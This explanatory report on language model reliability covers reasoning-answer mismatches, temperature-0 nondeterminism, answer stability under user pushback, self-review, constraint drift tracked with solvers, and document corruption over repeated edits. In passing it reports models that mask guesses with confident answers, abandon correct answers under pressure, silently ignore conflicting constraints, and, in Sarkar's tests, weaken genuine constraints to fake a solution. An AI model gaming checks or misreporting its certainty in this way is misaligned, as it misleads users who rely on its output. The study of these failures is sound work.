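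The 26% figure needs particular caution because Google provides only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, which may leave out the step that led to the answer. Santano also counted reasoning that was missing, confused or too thin to support the answer, which are not contradictions. In a test with known examples, the scanner identified three quarters of the answers that reversed their reasoning, but none of the five cases in which the reasoning contradicted itself.

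*Beg to Differ* (2025) reports that older open models gave answers that didn't match their own reasoning 5% to 13% of the time overall. The rate was higher among wrong answers, reaching 28% for one model in Korean, so a mismatch is a useful warning that an answer may be wrong. But in English, on average, about nine out of ten wrong answers agreed with the reasoning before them.

Some mismatches come from a mistake in reversing a comparison. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) describes models that are asked how A relates to B, work out how B relates to A, and then swap the names back without reversing the relation. For example, if an engineer asks whether a pump's motor is heavier or lighter than its housing, the model might correctly work out that the housing is lighter than the motor, but then answer that the motor is lighter than the housing.

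A model may also sound more certain in its answer than in its reasoning. In an example from *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025), a model writes in its reasoning that it guessed, but confidently explains the choice in its answer. An engineer who reads only the answer would see no sign of the guess. Santano points out that even when the reasoning and the answer match, the model may have written the reasoning to fit an answer it would have given anyway.

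### Why agreement doesn't show that a statement is true

Two contradictory statements can't both be true, so a contradiction reveals an error even without an outside source. This helps when online text can neither confirm nor refute a claim, as Mündler and colleagues found for 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictory claims. In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, both statements were wrong.

Agreement is much weaker evidence than contradiction. Suppose a draft lists 100 material properties, ten of them wrong, and an engineer has the model write each one again. The model repeats the 90 correct values and four of the wrong ones, and changes the other six. A perfect contradiction detector would flag those six, but four of the 94 values that agreed would still be wrong.

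Liew and colleagues call those four stubborn errors. To study such errors, they sampled five answers to each question at temperature 1 and kept only the questions whose answers closely agreed in meaning. They tested whether various detectors could separate the consistently wrong answers from the consistently right ones. They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

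Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of sampled answers differ, scored between 0.58 and 0.71 on the questions with consistent answers. Liew and colleagues call this a collapse, but the method scored only 0.48 to 0.71 on the full question sets with the same two models. In two of the six comparisons, it did better on the questions with consistent answers. Logic therefore gives a stronger reason than this experiment to think that such detectors miss errors that a model repeats consistently.

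Liew and colleagues' own detector scored 0.70 to 0.78. It adds a little noise to the model's internal representation of the question and measures how much this changes the gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust a model. The idea is that a memorised mistake is more fragile than a fact the model learned from many sources. The detector may wrongly flag rare facts, and it requires access to the model's parameters, so users of Claude or GPT can't apply it. It was tested only on older open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

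Kim and colleagues give a rough idea of how common persistent errors are. Of the questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly, the model answered 62% correctly after at least one change of wording, instruction or sampling setting. For 36%, every answer was wrong and none expressed doubt. A consistency check would still catch some of that 36%, because a model can give a different wrong answer each time.

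Adding an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain reduced that share from 36% to 4%. The models didn't necessarily express doubt every time, because a question left the group if they did so on even one variation. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the remaining errors on average, compared with 36% of the errors that a rewording could correct.

Persistent errors are also hard to correct. Methods that gave the model outside information corrected about 20% of the persistent errors they detected, while methods that relied on the model alone corrected almost none. Kim and colleagues suggest that outside information helps only if it includes the missing fact. For example, a data sheet on the pump's motor would not help a model that has learned the wrong density for aluminium.

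## Does a model give the same answer when asked again or asked to check itself?

A model usually gives the same answer when asked again, but it can write different text from an identical prompt even at temperature 0. A repeated answer can also be wrong every time. The best current models answer simple questions correctly 96% to 98% of the time on one try, but they get every attempt and every close variant right much less often. Models may also abandon a correct answer when a user objects, or approve a mistake when they review their own work.

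### The same prompt at temperature 0

Identical prompts sometimes produce different text even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove chance. The differences come from the way computers round numbers.

A chip stores each number to a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

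The order of the additions can depend on how busy the server is. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the additions changes with the size of the batch. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab demonstrates this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Repeating the same multiplication of two tables of numbers 1,000 times gave identical results, but calculating one row alone gave a different result from calculating it in a batch of 2,048 rows. A user who sends the same prompt twice can't control how many requests other people send at the same time.

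These differences are tiny, so they change the output only when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The two outputs differed from that point on.

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length before answering, varied most. Its accuracy on a 2024 maths competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. This is the "up to 9% variation" in the paper's summary, but a standard deviation that large across 12 results means the best and worst were at least 17 points apart. The competition has only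 30 problems, so a few changed answers move the score a lot. On a set of 500 maths problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points.

When the researchers used 32-bit numbers, which hold more digits than the usual 16-bit ones, the model had the same accuracy on the competition in all 12 set-ups, but it still got problems wrong.

It is unclear how often a typical user would see the answer change, and neither of the following results is a general rate. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B's reply to one prompt changed from the 58th token onward when the server processed eight copies together, but not with 32 or 128. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), software vendor Morph's account of work at Thinking Machines Lab, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs.

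### What deterministic serving achieves

Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the software's random choices, doesn't guarantee the same answer. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the seed controls the random choice of tokens but doesn't affect rounding. To keep rounding consistent, the server has to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running models, now offer modes that do this.

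The extra consistency slows the server down. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), adding a single request that needed deterministic output to a batch cut the server's total output by 56%. Newer methods are faster. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the shape of each calculation fixed and reports 15% to 324% more output than the usual deterministic method. However, *Vosti* (2026) found that the existing deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang could still produce slightly different token scores when other conditions changed, such as whether the server reused earlier calculations.

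Deterministic serving is useful for testing. If an engineer changes one line of a pump brief and the design changes, they can be confident that the new line caused it. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that software test suites and model judges often rely on such repeatability without having it. But deterministic serving doesn't make the answers more accurate, and a small change in the prompt's wording could still change them.

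### Easy questions and their close variants

*Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind benchmark, measures whether models get simple questions right every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions about text and images. One task is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic.

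The strictest score counts a family of four questions only if the model answers every question correctly on all four attempts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try but averaged 85.8% on this score. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score, 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

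Astra's errors were concentrated in a few families. It answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one try and got all 16 answers right in 92.4% of families, compared with the roughly 70% (0.978¹⁶) expected if its errors had been spread at random. These figures imply that it still got roughly 70% of the answers right in the remaining families. It may have answered the same question correctly on some attempts and not others, or it may have missed one variant every time. In the second case, repeating that question would not reveal the error, but asking a variant might.

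These scores don't show how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. Human raters also missed some questions, averaging 90.8% on a single attempt, according to Faisal. There is no human figure for 16 correct answers in a row.

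In *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Rojas (2026) reports that 316 questions, or 58% of the total, had images, but visual errors made up 73% of wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31%, and miscounted objects for 23%. Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. An engineer should therefore be more careful when a model counts bolts in a drawing than when it reads the number from a parts list.

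The exam gives credit only for correct answers, so a model that repeats the same wrong answer 16 times fails the family, though it would get full marks on a test that measured only agreement. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which compares models with human survey respondents, shows that a model can usually repeat its answers and still contradict itself. A model called Scout gave the same answer to a repeated question about 93% of the time, but gave contradictory answers to opposing personality statements about 21% of the time. Similarly, a model could say yes every time an engineer asks whether 24 V is the best supply for the pump, and also say yes every time the engineer asks whether 48 V is the best.

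### When a user challenges a correct answer

Asking "Are you sure?" repeats the question but also pressures the model to change its answer. *Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) measured how long nine models kept a correct answer under such pressure. The results are for an older generation of models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1.

The researchers used 700 questions from 39 academic subjects and kept only the conversations in which the model's first answer was correct. They then sent the model up to eight challenges. Some were misleading or rude, and others appealed to emotion, an expert's opinion or what most people think. The researchers recorded when the model first gave an answer inconsistent with the correct one.

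They analysed the results with survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment. The hazard h(t) is the probability that a model changes its answer at round t, given that it has kept it until then. The probability that it still has the correct answer after round t is

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

If the hazard were 10% in every round, for example, the model would have a 43% chance of keeping its answer through all eight challenges. A conversation with no change by round 8 is still informative, because it shows that the model kept its answer for at least eight rounds.

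In a test set of 140 conversations, the model changed its answer within eight rounds in 88, after 5.7 rounds on average. The strongest predictor was a sudden shift in meaning from one user message to the next, which the researchers measured by converting each message to a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing consecutive lists. For GPT-4o, each additional unit of shift multiplied the estimated hazard (the risk of a change at a given point if none had happened yet) by about 4.7. However, all the challenges came from fixed templates, so a large shift may only show that the user messages had switched to a more effective kind of pressure.

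The total shift over a conversation can only grow with each round, so longer conversations will tend to have larger totals whatever the reason they lasted. It is therefore doubtful that a larger total protects a model, as Li and colleagues also conclude, suggesting that the model may adapt. Their conclusion is also hard to reconcile with their description of the quarter of conversations with the largest totals as high-risk, with a median of 4.2 rounds before the answer changed, compared with at least 7.8 in low-risk conversations.

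The predictors could still support a warning system. A monitor based on them raised an advance alert in 76% of the conversations where the model gave way, typically two rounds ahead. It raised a false alarm in 19% of the others. The researchers ran it only on finished conversations, so they don't know whether a warning would have helped.

Because every conversation began with a correct answer, a model that never changed its answer would have scored perfectly. In real work, the same model would also keep a wrong density when questioned. An engineer who suspects an error will learn little from asking "Are you sure?", since a model may change a right answer or keep a wrong one. Pasting in the relevant line of a materials table gives the model evidence for changing its answer and lets the engineer check the answer directly.

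### When a model grades its own work

Many automated systems ask a model to write something and then ask the same model whether the result is good enough. This works only if the model applies the same standard both times. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, an ICML 2026 paper, tested 10 leading models on 491 concepts. Each model produced an output that used a concept and later evaluated its own output. Here, a model is self-consistent if it applies the concept the same way when writing and when evaluating.

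For example, an engineer might ask a model to write a hard constraint for a pump, and the model might write "The pump should be reasonably light", which no one could mark as met or not met. If the model later rejects the sentence for that reason, it has used two different standards, and if it accepts the sentence, it is consistent but wrong.

Self-consistency varied substantially between the 10 models in the study, and the more self-consistent models tended to be more vulnerable to medical mistakes that physicians had validated. One plausible explanation is that a model that consistently misunderstands something makes the mistake and then approves it, while a less consistent model sometimes catches the mistake.

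The study gives a reason not to choose a model for review work just because its answers are usually consistent, but it doesn't show that making a given model more consistent would make it less accurate. Ten models are too few to rule out other differences between them as the explanation, and the evidence linking consistency to mistakes comes only from medicine.

### Stable verdicts with changing reasons

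A model judge can also reach the same verdict every time without a stable basis for it. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four models check whether 320 pieces of workplace writing followed their instructions. The judges, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, evaluated each piece 90 times at temperature 0. They gave a yes-or-no verdict and a short justification for each instruction.

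On average, more than 99% of the verdicts agreed. Shergadwala measured how stable the reasons were by extracting the key evidence from each justification, such as a word count or a quotation, and calculating the share of runs that gave the most common version.

| What the judge had to check | Runs giving the most common reason |
| --- | --- |
| At most 200 words | 19% |
| "Action-oriented" writing | 35% |
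| No corporate jargon | 76% |
| At least two project examples | 96% |
| A specific phrase about areas for growth | 99% |

A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in another, and pass the text both times because both counts are under the 200-word limit. At least one of those counts is wrong. The verdict may still be correct if the text is well below the limit, but near the limit a wrong count could pass a text that is too long. The study measured only whether the verdicts were stable, not how many were correct.

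The low scores need careful interpretation. The method treated 155 and 156 words as different reasons, so even small counting errors lowered the score. For the less objective instructions, different reasons can all be valid. A judge that cites "transform" in one run and "lead" in the next may have found two good examples of action-oriented writing. The changing word counts are a clearer sign of a problem, because a text has only one correct count.

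Shergadwala recommends having ordinary code check anything it can, such as word counts, formats and exact phrases, and using model judges for qualities such as tone.

### What this means for reviewing a design

Suppose an engineer asks a model ten times whether a pump design meets a 12 kg limit. The model says yes each time, but its justifications give totals of 11.2, 11.6 and 11.9 kg for the same parts list. At least two of those totals are wrong, so the ten matching answers are poor evidence that the design meets the limit. The engineer should compare the totals as well as the answers, or have a program do the addition.

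If all ten justifications give 11.5 kg, the result is repeatable but could still be based on the wrong density for aluminium. A program that added up the model's figures would get the same total, so it would not catch that error.

Self-review can still help find omissions and obvious conflicts, and a rejection is a good reason to look again. An approval is weaker evidence because the reviewer may share the writer's misunderstanding.

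### Changing the model during a conversation

A different model that takes over a conversation won't necessarily give an independent second opinion. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had one model write every reply except the last and a second model write the last, then compared the results with conversations in which the second model wrote every reply. They tested every pairing of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks.

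The Multi-IF benchmark adds new format rules over three turns. Switching models partway through changed the share of conversations that met all the rules. The largest gain was 13 percentage points, when GPT-5-nano took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the largest loss was nearly 8, when Claude Haiku 4.5 took over from GPT-5-nano. This share also depends partly on how well the first model followed the early rules, so the second model didn't necessarily improve or decline by that much.

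Of the 72 switches between different models, 18 had a statistically significant effect on Multi-IF, where chance alone would produce about four. On the other benchmark, which asks a series of questions about a passage, 16 were significant, and the largest changes were about 4 points out of 100. Users may not know about a switch, because a service can switch models after an upgrade or when its usual model is unavailable. Khraishi and colleagues recommend recording which model wrote each reply and testing the new model on old conversations before a planned switch.

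The second model could have reread the passage at any point, because it stayed in the context. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes treated the first model's answers as settled and kept its own consistent with them. An engineer who wants a second model to review a pump design may therefore do better to start a new conversation with only the brief and the draft, so that the second model doesn't see the first model's arguments for its choices.

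## Is drift or contradiction the larger problem when constraints accumulate?

In Kawada's benchmark, which counts the two failures separately, drift made up at least 98% of the errors that remained after an automatic repair step. But the users' constraints never conflicted, so a contradiction could arise only from a mistake in recording them. The result therefore doesn't show that contradictions are rare in real projects. The benchmark shows that a program can confirm a list of constraints is consistent and still miss an answer that breaks one.

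### Three outcomes of a turn

A ledger is a list of the constraints accepted so far, which software keeps outside the model's prose. In Kawada's system, a language model turns each new constraint into a formal statement, such as "Bob's day is not Tuesday", and software adds it to the ledger. A program called a solver then searches for an answer that meets every constraint in the ledger. If such an answer exists, the ledger is satisfiable.

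Suppose Ana, Bob and Chen must each work one day from Monday to Wednesday, with one person a day. The user adds a constraint at each turn, and the model replies with a full schedule.

| Turn | New constraint | Model's schedule (Mon, Tue, Wed) | Is the ledger satisfiable? | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Bob can't work on Tuesday | Bob, Ana, Chen | Yes | Consistent |
| 2 | Chen must work on Monday | Chen, Bob, Ana | Yes | Drift |
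| 3 | Ana must work on Wednesday | Chen, Bob, Ana | No | Contradiction |

At turn 2, the order Chen, Ana, Bob would have met both constraints, but the model put Bob on Tuesday. At turn 3, no schedule works, because Tuesday is the only day left for Bob.

If L is the ledger and A is the model's answer, the definitions are:

- Consistent: L is satisfiable, and A meets every constraint in L.
- Drift: L is satisfiable, but A breaks at least one constraint in L.
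- Contradiction: L is unsatisfiable, whatever A contains.

"Contradiction" here refers only to the stored constraints. If the model had written "Bob is off on Tuesday" at turn 1, its schedule at turn 2 would contradict that statement, but Kawada would still count the turn as drift.

### How accuracy falls as the list grows

Kawada's benchmark, DRIFT-BENCH, has 816 test problems. (An unrelated benchmark of how agents handle faulty requests is also called *DRIFT-BENCH*.) In the logic-grid problems, the model matches four people with colours, pets and professions. In the scheduling problems, it assigns five to seven events to time slots, and in the seating problems, it places six to eight people around a table. Conversations last four to ten turns, and each turn adds one to three constraints, for a total of about 12. The model gives a complete answer at every turn, and the answer is correct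 if it meets all of the user's constraints so far.

All four models tested were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The largest, gpt-oss-120b, was correct 93% of the time at turn one and 40% at turn ten, even with the repair step. Qwen3-8B fell from 72% to 6%.

A rough calculation suggests that a fixed risk of error from each new constraint could explain most of this fall, though Kawada argues that the fall is too steep for that. If gpt-oss-120b had an independent 93% chance of meeting each turn's constraints, it would meet those of all ten turns 48% of the time (0.93¹⁰), not far above the actual 40%. The same calculation for Qwen3-8B gives 4%, slightly below the actual 6%.

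A longer list of constraints is harder to satisfy even in a single message. Kawada didn't test the same lists in single messages, so the benchmark can't show how much of the fall comes from the conversation itself.

### Finding the constraints that conflict

When a ledger is unsatisfiable, a minimal unsatisfiable subset is more helpful for fixing it than "no solution" because it shows which constraints to reconsider. It is a group of constraints that can't all hold together but could if any one of them were removed.

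Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, uses a simple method to find one. A program takes out each constraint in turn and runs the solver on the rest. If there is still no solution, the constraint stays out, and otherwise it goes back in. Suppose the schedule's ledger also says that Monday's shift starts at 9:00:

- Without the start time, there is still no valid schedule, so the start time stays out.
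- Without Bob's constraint, the order Chen, Bob, Ana works, so Bob's constraint goes back.
- Without Chen's constraint, the order Bob, Chen, Ana works, so Chen's constraint goes back.
- Without Ana's constraint, the order Chen, Ana, Bob works, so Ana's constraint goes back.

The three people's constraints remain, and comparing them in pairs would not reveal the conflict. *LTLGuard* (2026) gives a similar example from software with three requirements: the system grants every request, the system grants no requests, and someone makes a request. The first two are compatible as long as nobody makes a request.

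### The repair loop and what it fixed

Kawada's repair method, MUS-Repair, is named after these subsets. After each reply, the solver checks whether the ledger is satisfiable and whether the answer meets it. Other checks detect missing or unreadable answers. If a check fails, the model receives a message stating the type of problem and, if the ledger is unsatisfiable, a minimal unsatisfiable subset. The model can then retry up to twice.

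Kawada compared the repair loop with three simpler methods: asking for the answer directly, allowing a few lines of reasoning first, and showing the model the ledger without checking the answer. The loop beat the best of these by 1.8 to 15.0 percentage points, depending on the model. The alarms in the table include those raised during retries.

| Model | Best accuracy without repair | Accuracy with repair | Alarms: answer breaks ledger | Alarms: ledger unsatisfiable | Remaining errors: drift | Remaining errors: contradiction |
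| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2% | 30.0% | 12,089 | 1 | 3,970 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.4% | 38.2% | 10,489 | 212 | 3,438 | 66 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 53.7% | 68.7% | 5,300 | 2 | 1,774 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 54.0% | 62.7% | 6,255 | 4 | 2,115 | 2 |

gpt-oss-20b gained 15.0 points even though the ledger check raised only two alarms. Almost all of it must have come from checking the answers and asking again, because the loop sends a minimal unsatisfiable subset only when the ledger is unsatisfiable. Some of the gain may have come from the extra attempts, which the other methods didn't get.

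Showing the model the ledger without checking the answer had mixed results. Compared with asking directly, it raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy by 1.9 points but lowered Qwen3-8B's by 3.0 and gpt-oss-120b's by 2.1. Pasting a list of requirements into every message therefore may not make a model follow them more closely.

The loop also often failed to correct drift. In turns where an answer broke the ledger, the final answer was correct only 4% of the time for Qwen3-8B and 33% for gpt-oss-20b, possibly because the feedback didn't identify the broken constraint. Kawada suggests adding this information, and a test on medical software gives some evidence that it would help.

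In that test, from *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 65 questions about what a dialysis machine must do in a given situation. A solver checked each answer against the machine's requirements, and the model could revise a rejected answer up to five times. Final accuracy was 58.5% when the feedback was only a general rejection, 80.0% when it named the violated requirements, and 98.5% when it also included a counterexample, a machine state that the requirements allow but the answer rules out. A counterexample can come close to giving away the answer, for instance by showing the alarm on when the model had left it off. Naming the violated requirements gives away less but still helped considerably.

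### Is drift really 98% to 100% of the remaining errors?

The percentage is right under Kawada's definitions, but the benchmark's design made any other result unlikely. The problem generator discarded any new constraint that conflicted with earlier ones, so turn 3 of the Bob example could not have occurred. An unsatisfiable ledger therefore meant that a model had recorded a constraint wrongly. Kawada attributes most of these cases to Qwen3-32B extracting constraints too aggressively.

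Measuring the split after repair could also have inflated drift's share, since the repair step was partly designed to remove contradictions. The alarm counts suggest this effect was small. Three of the models almost never had an unsatisfiable ledger even before repair, and for Qwen3-32B the repair loop restored a satisfiable ledger in only about 15 of 87 affected turns. One likely reason is that a retry replaces only the constraints recorded in the latest turn, so an earlier mistake stays in the ledger.

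The drift category is also broad. It includes wrong answers at turn one, when there is no earlier constraint to forget. It also includes answers that break a constraint from the same message. In one seating problem, the user said that Charlie and Frank must not sit together, and Qwen3-8B immediately put them in seats 6 and 7. Two turns later, it moved Karen out of seat 3, where the user had placed her at the start. Only the second error fits Kawada's description of drift as forgetting. (Both errors occurred without the repair loop.)

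For each of the two gpt-oss models, the paper's tables imply that the drift category includes about 170 errors, or 8% to 10% of the total, from turns with no alarm for a conflict between the answer and the ledger. Some of these answers may have been incomplete. Others may have satisfied a ledger that lacked one of the user's constraints, so checking them against it would not have caught the error.

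Many errors probably came from the difficulty of the puzzles. Forgetting is not a convincing explanation for a second or third failure, because the repair loop gave the model the ledger and flagged its answer as wrong. It was not a convincing explanation in Kruthof's DriftBench either. With repair, gpt-oss-120b answered 87% of scheduling turns correctly but only 36% of seating turns, where moving one person can break several other constraints.

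Stronger models or more room to reason might give much better results. Kawada tested none of the leading commercial models, and even the prompt that asked for reasoning limited it to three short bullet points. In Sarkar's tests on 77 other constraint problems, each given in a single message, asking Gemma 4 31B to reason before answering raised its accuracy from 74.0% to 98.7%.

The split also depends on what goes into the ledger. Kawada's records the user's constraints but not the model's answers. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) recorded both. Its models answered groups of about five related questions about the same facts, such as whether two meetings could overlap and whether a room had enough space for them. When gpt-oss-120b answered each question separately, only 52% of the groups were satisfiable. In Kawada's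 tests, the same model's ledger was almost always satisfiable.

The remaining 48% include single answers that conflict with the supplied facts, as well as conflicts between two answers. Still, the comparison shows how much the count depends on the definition of a contradiction. If Kawada's ledger had recorded "Bob works on Tuesday" from the model's schedule at turn 2, the same mistake would have counted as a contradiction.

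Even so, checking the stored constraints doesn't check the answer. For gpt-oss-20b, a system that checked only the stored constraints would have raised two alarms, while the check on the answers raised 5,300. In a pump design, a program could confirm that the limits on mass, flow and cost are compatible, but it would also have to compare the draft's figures with those limits.

The ledger also needs checking against what the user asked for. Hall and Eiers changed each of 64 dialysis requirements in turn, for example by reversing a rule that the machine must disconnect and sound an alarm when the dialysis fluid falls below 33 °C. All 64 altered sets were still satisfiable, so a consistency check would have missed every change. Comparing the altered requirements with the originals revealed 63 of the 64 changes. Similarly, a system model can be internally consistent without conforming to its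 requirements.

### When requirements can conflict

Real requirements often conflict. *Req-Space* (2026) describes a survey of 228 companies in ten countries, which found that inconsistent requirements and changing goals were recurring problems. Such requirements could make a ledger unsatisfiable even if the software recorded every constraint correctly, and contradictions would probably account for a larger share of failures than in Kawada's benchmark.

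Without a ledger, the user may never learn about a conflict. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added conflicting constraints to writing tasks, such as asking for an email with exactly five sentences and also at least ten sentences. GPT-4o answered without mentioning the problem in 97.5% of cases with one or two conflicts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet alerted the user most often, but in only 45% of cases. Both models were good at detecting conflicts when asked directly.

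Models also tended to follow whichever of two conflicting constraints came later. If an engineer sets a 12 kg limit and later asks for a steel housing that makes the limit impossible to meet, the model may add the housing and exceed the limit without mentioning it. This would look like drift to anyone who checked only the mass, but the requirements contradict each other, so the engineer would need to change one of them.

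When told to look for conflicts, GPT-4o ignored only 4% of single conflicts, but it also asked for clarification on 40% of tasks that had no conflict.

A solver can prove that a set of formal constraints has no solution, but a model given that result may still produce a false solution. Fourteen of Sarkar's 77 problems were impossible. DeepSeek-V3.2 translated each problem into formal constraints and could revise its translation if the solver found no solution. When the feedback was only that no solution existed, the model produced a false solution for 11 of the 14, typically by weakening a genuine constraint until the solver succeeded. When the feedback included a minimal unsatisfiable subset, the model produced a false solution for only one of the 14.

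The subset may not explain the whole difference. The feedback that contained it also included an instruction to leave the constraints unchanged if the problem was truly impossible, which the shorter message lacked. In the example Sarkar traces, the subset contained just one general rule, so it can't have narrowed the search much. With Gemma 4 31B, neither kind of feedback led to invented solutions. Salla and colleagues isolated the effect of the subset more directly and found a small benefit. On average across five models, repair made 88% of the groups of answers satisfiable without the subset and 91% with it.

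An unsatisfiable result can also come from a bad translation. In one *LTLGuard* test, a model translated a reworded version of "requests will not be granted" as "there will be no requests". The solver still found a conflict, but for the wrong reason. An engineer should compare the conflicting formal constraints with the original wording before changing a requirement.

Some conflicts leave the ledger satisfiable. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) points out that rules may conflict only when several of them apply to the same situation. Suppose a pump must run at full speed when the coolant is above 40 °C and at half speed at night. A solver checking whether both rules can hold will find a solution, such as a cool afternoon, so the engineer has to test the case of a hot night to find the conflict.

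Requirements can also interfere with each other even when they're logically compatible. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that for about 11.4% of requirement pairs, adding one to the prompt lowered a model's accuracy on the other by more than 5%. For example, making a product description easier to skim interfered with other formatting requirements. A solver wouldn't report a conflict here, because an answer that meets both requirements may exist even if the model is less likely to write it.

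## How much do documents degrade when a model edits them repeatedly?

In the main test of repeated editing, three of the strongest models of early 2026 deleted or corrupted an average of about 25% of a document's content over 20 edits. Python code survived almost intact. Any change the user didn't ask for counts as a deviation from the input. Nobody checked the documents between edits, and the software around the models was simple. A well-designed system may do much better, but there is little direct evidence of how much.

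### Making an edit and then reversing it

Scoring an edited document usually requires a correct version to compare it with, which an expert has to write. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids this with round trips. A model edits a document, then receives the result with an instruction to reverse the edit. If it carries out both instructions perfectly, it returns the original document.

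One of the documents is an accounting ledger from Hack Club, a non-profit. The first instruction tells the model to split the ledger's payments into a separate file for each expense category, and the second tells it to merge the files back into one, sorted by date. If a $50 payment comes back as $500, or doesn't come back at all, the model made a mistake in one of the two steps.

Each step runs in a new session, so the model can't look back at the original. Laban told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that the models also don't know whether they are making an edit or reversing one.

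The benchmark, DELEGATE-52, links ten round trips into a chain of 20 interactions. Each round trip starts with the document that the previous one produced, so earlier damage stays in. The score compares the result with the original:

score after k interactions = similarity(original, document after k/2 round trips).

DELEGATE-52 has 310 work environments from 52 professional domains, including crystallography, accounting and music notation. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, a set of reversible edits, and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractor files, which are on a related topic but irrelevant to the edits.

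### Comparing content instead of wording

Comparing the two versions character by character would give misleading scores. Changing "200 g of butter" to "0.2 kg of butter" leaves a recipe correct, while changing it to "800 g of butter" alters only one character but makes the recipe wrong. Laban and colleagues therefore wrote a parser, a program that converts a document into structured data, for each domain. For recipes, the ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score, and the tips for 20%.

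They also checked whether a model judge could replace the parsers. Across 9,851 comparisons, GPT-5.4's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the parser scores, where 1 would mean both put the documents in the same order. When the two versions were of similar length, so the damage couldn't be detected from missing text, the correlation was only 0.47. Judges tended to give high ratings to documents that looked right but contained serious errors.

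### Scores after 20 interactions

The table shows results for seven of the 19 models. The last column gives the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

| Model (2026 test) | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
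| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 74.4 | 66.1 | 60.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The top three models averaged a score of 75 after 20 interactions, which is where the 25% figure comes from. The average across all 19 models was about 50. The parsers weight some parts of a document more than others, so a score of 75 doesn't mean that exactly a quarter of the lines are wrong.

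A short trial can fail to show how much models will differ on a long job. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after two interactions, but their scores were 16 points apart after 20.

Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" for a domain if it scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready for 11 of the 52 domains. Python was the only domain for which most models (17 of 19) were ready. More than 80% of the model and domain combinations ended with a score of 80% or lower.

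Image models did much worse. In a small test with six photographs, the best of nine models scored 30 after 20 interactions. However, the researchers used a different measure of similarity, and photographs are very different from engineering drawings.

### Science and engineering files

In a separate test of GPT-5.2 with one round trip per document, science and engineering files degraded less than most others.

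| Category | Average score after one round trip |
| --- | --- |
| Science and engineering | 97.3 |
| Code and configuration | 95.6 |
| Creative work and media | 94.4 |
| Structured records | 91.5 |
| Everyday documents | 89.9 |

All of these averages are below the 98% a model needs after ten round trips to count as ready. They also come from one model, so they don't show how well the leading models preserve engineering files over a long job.

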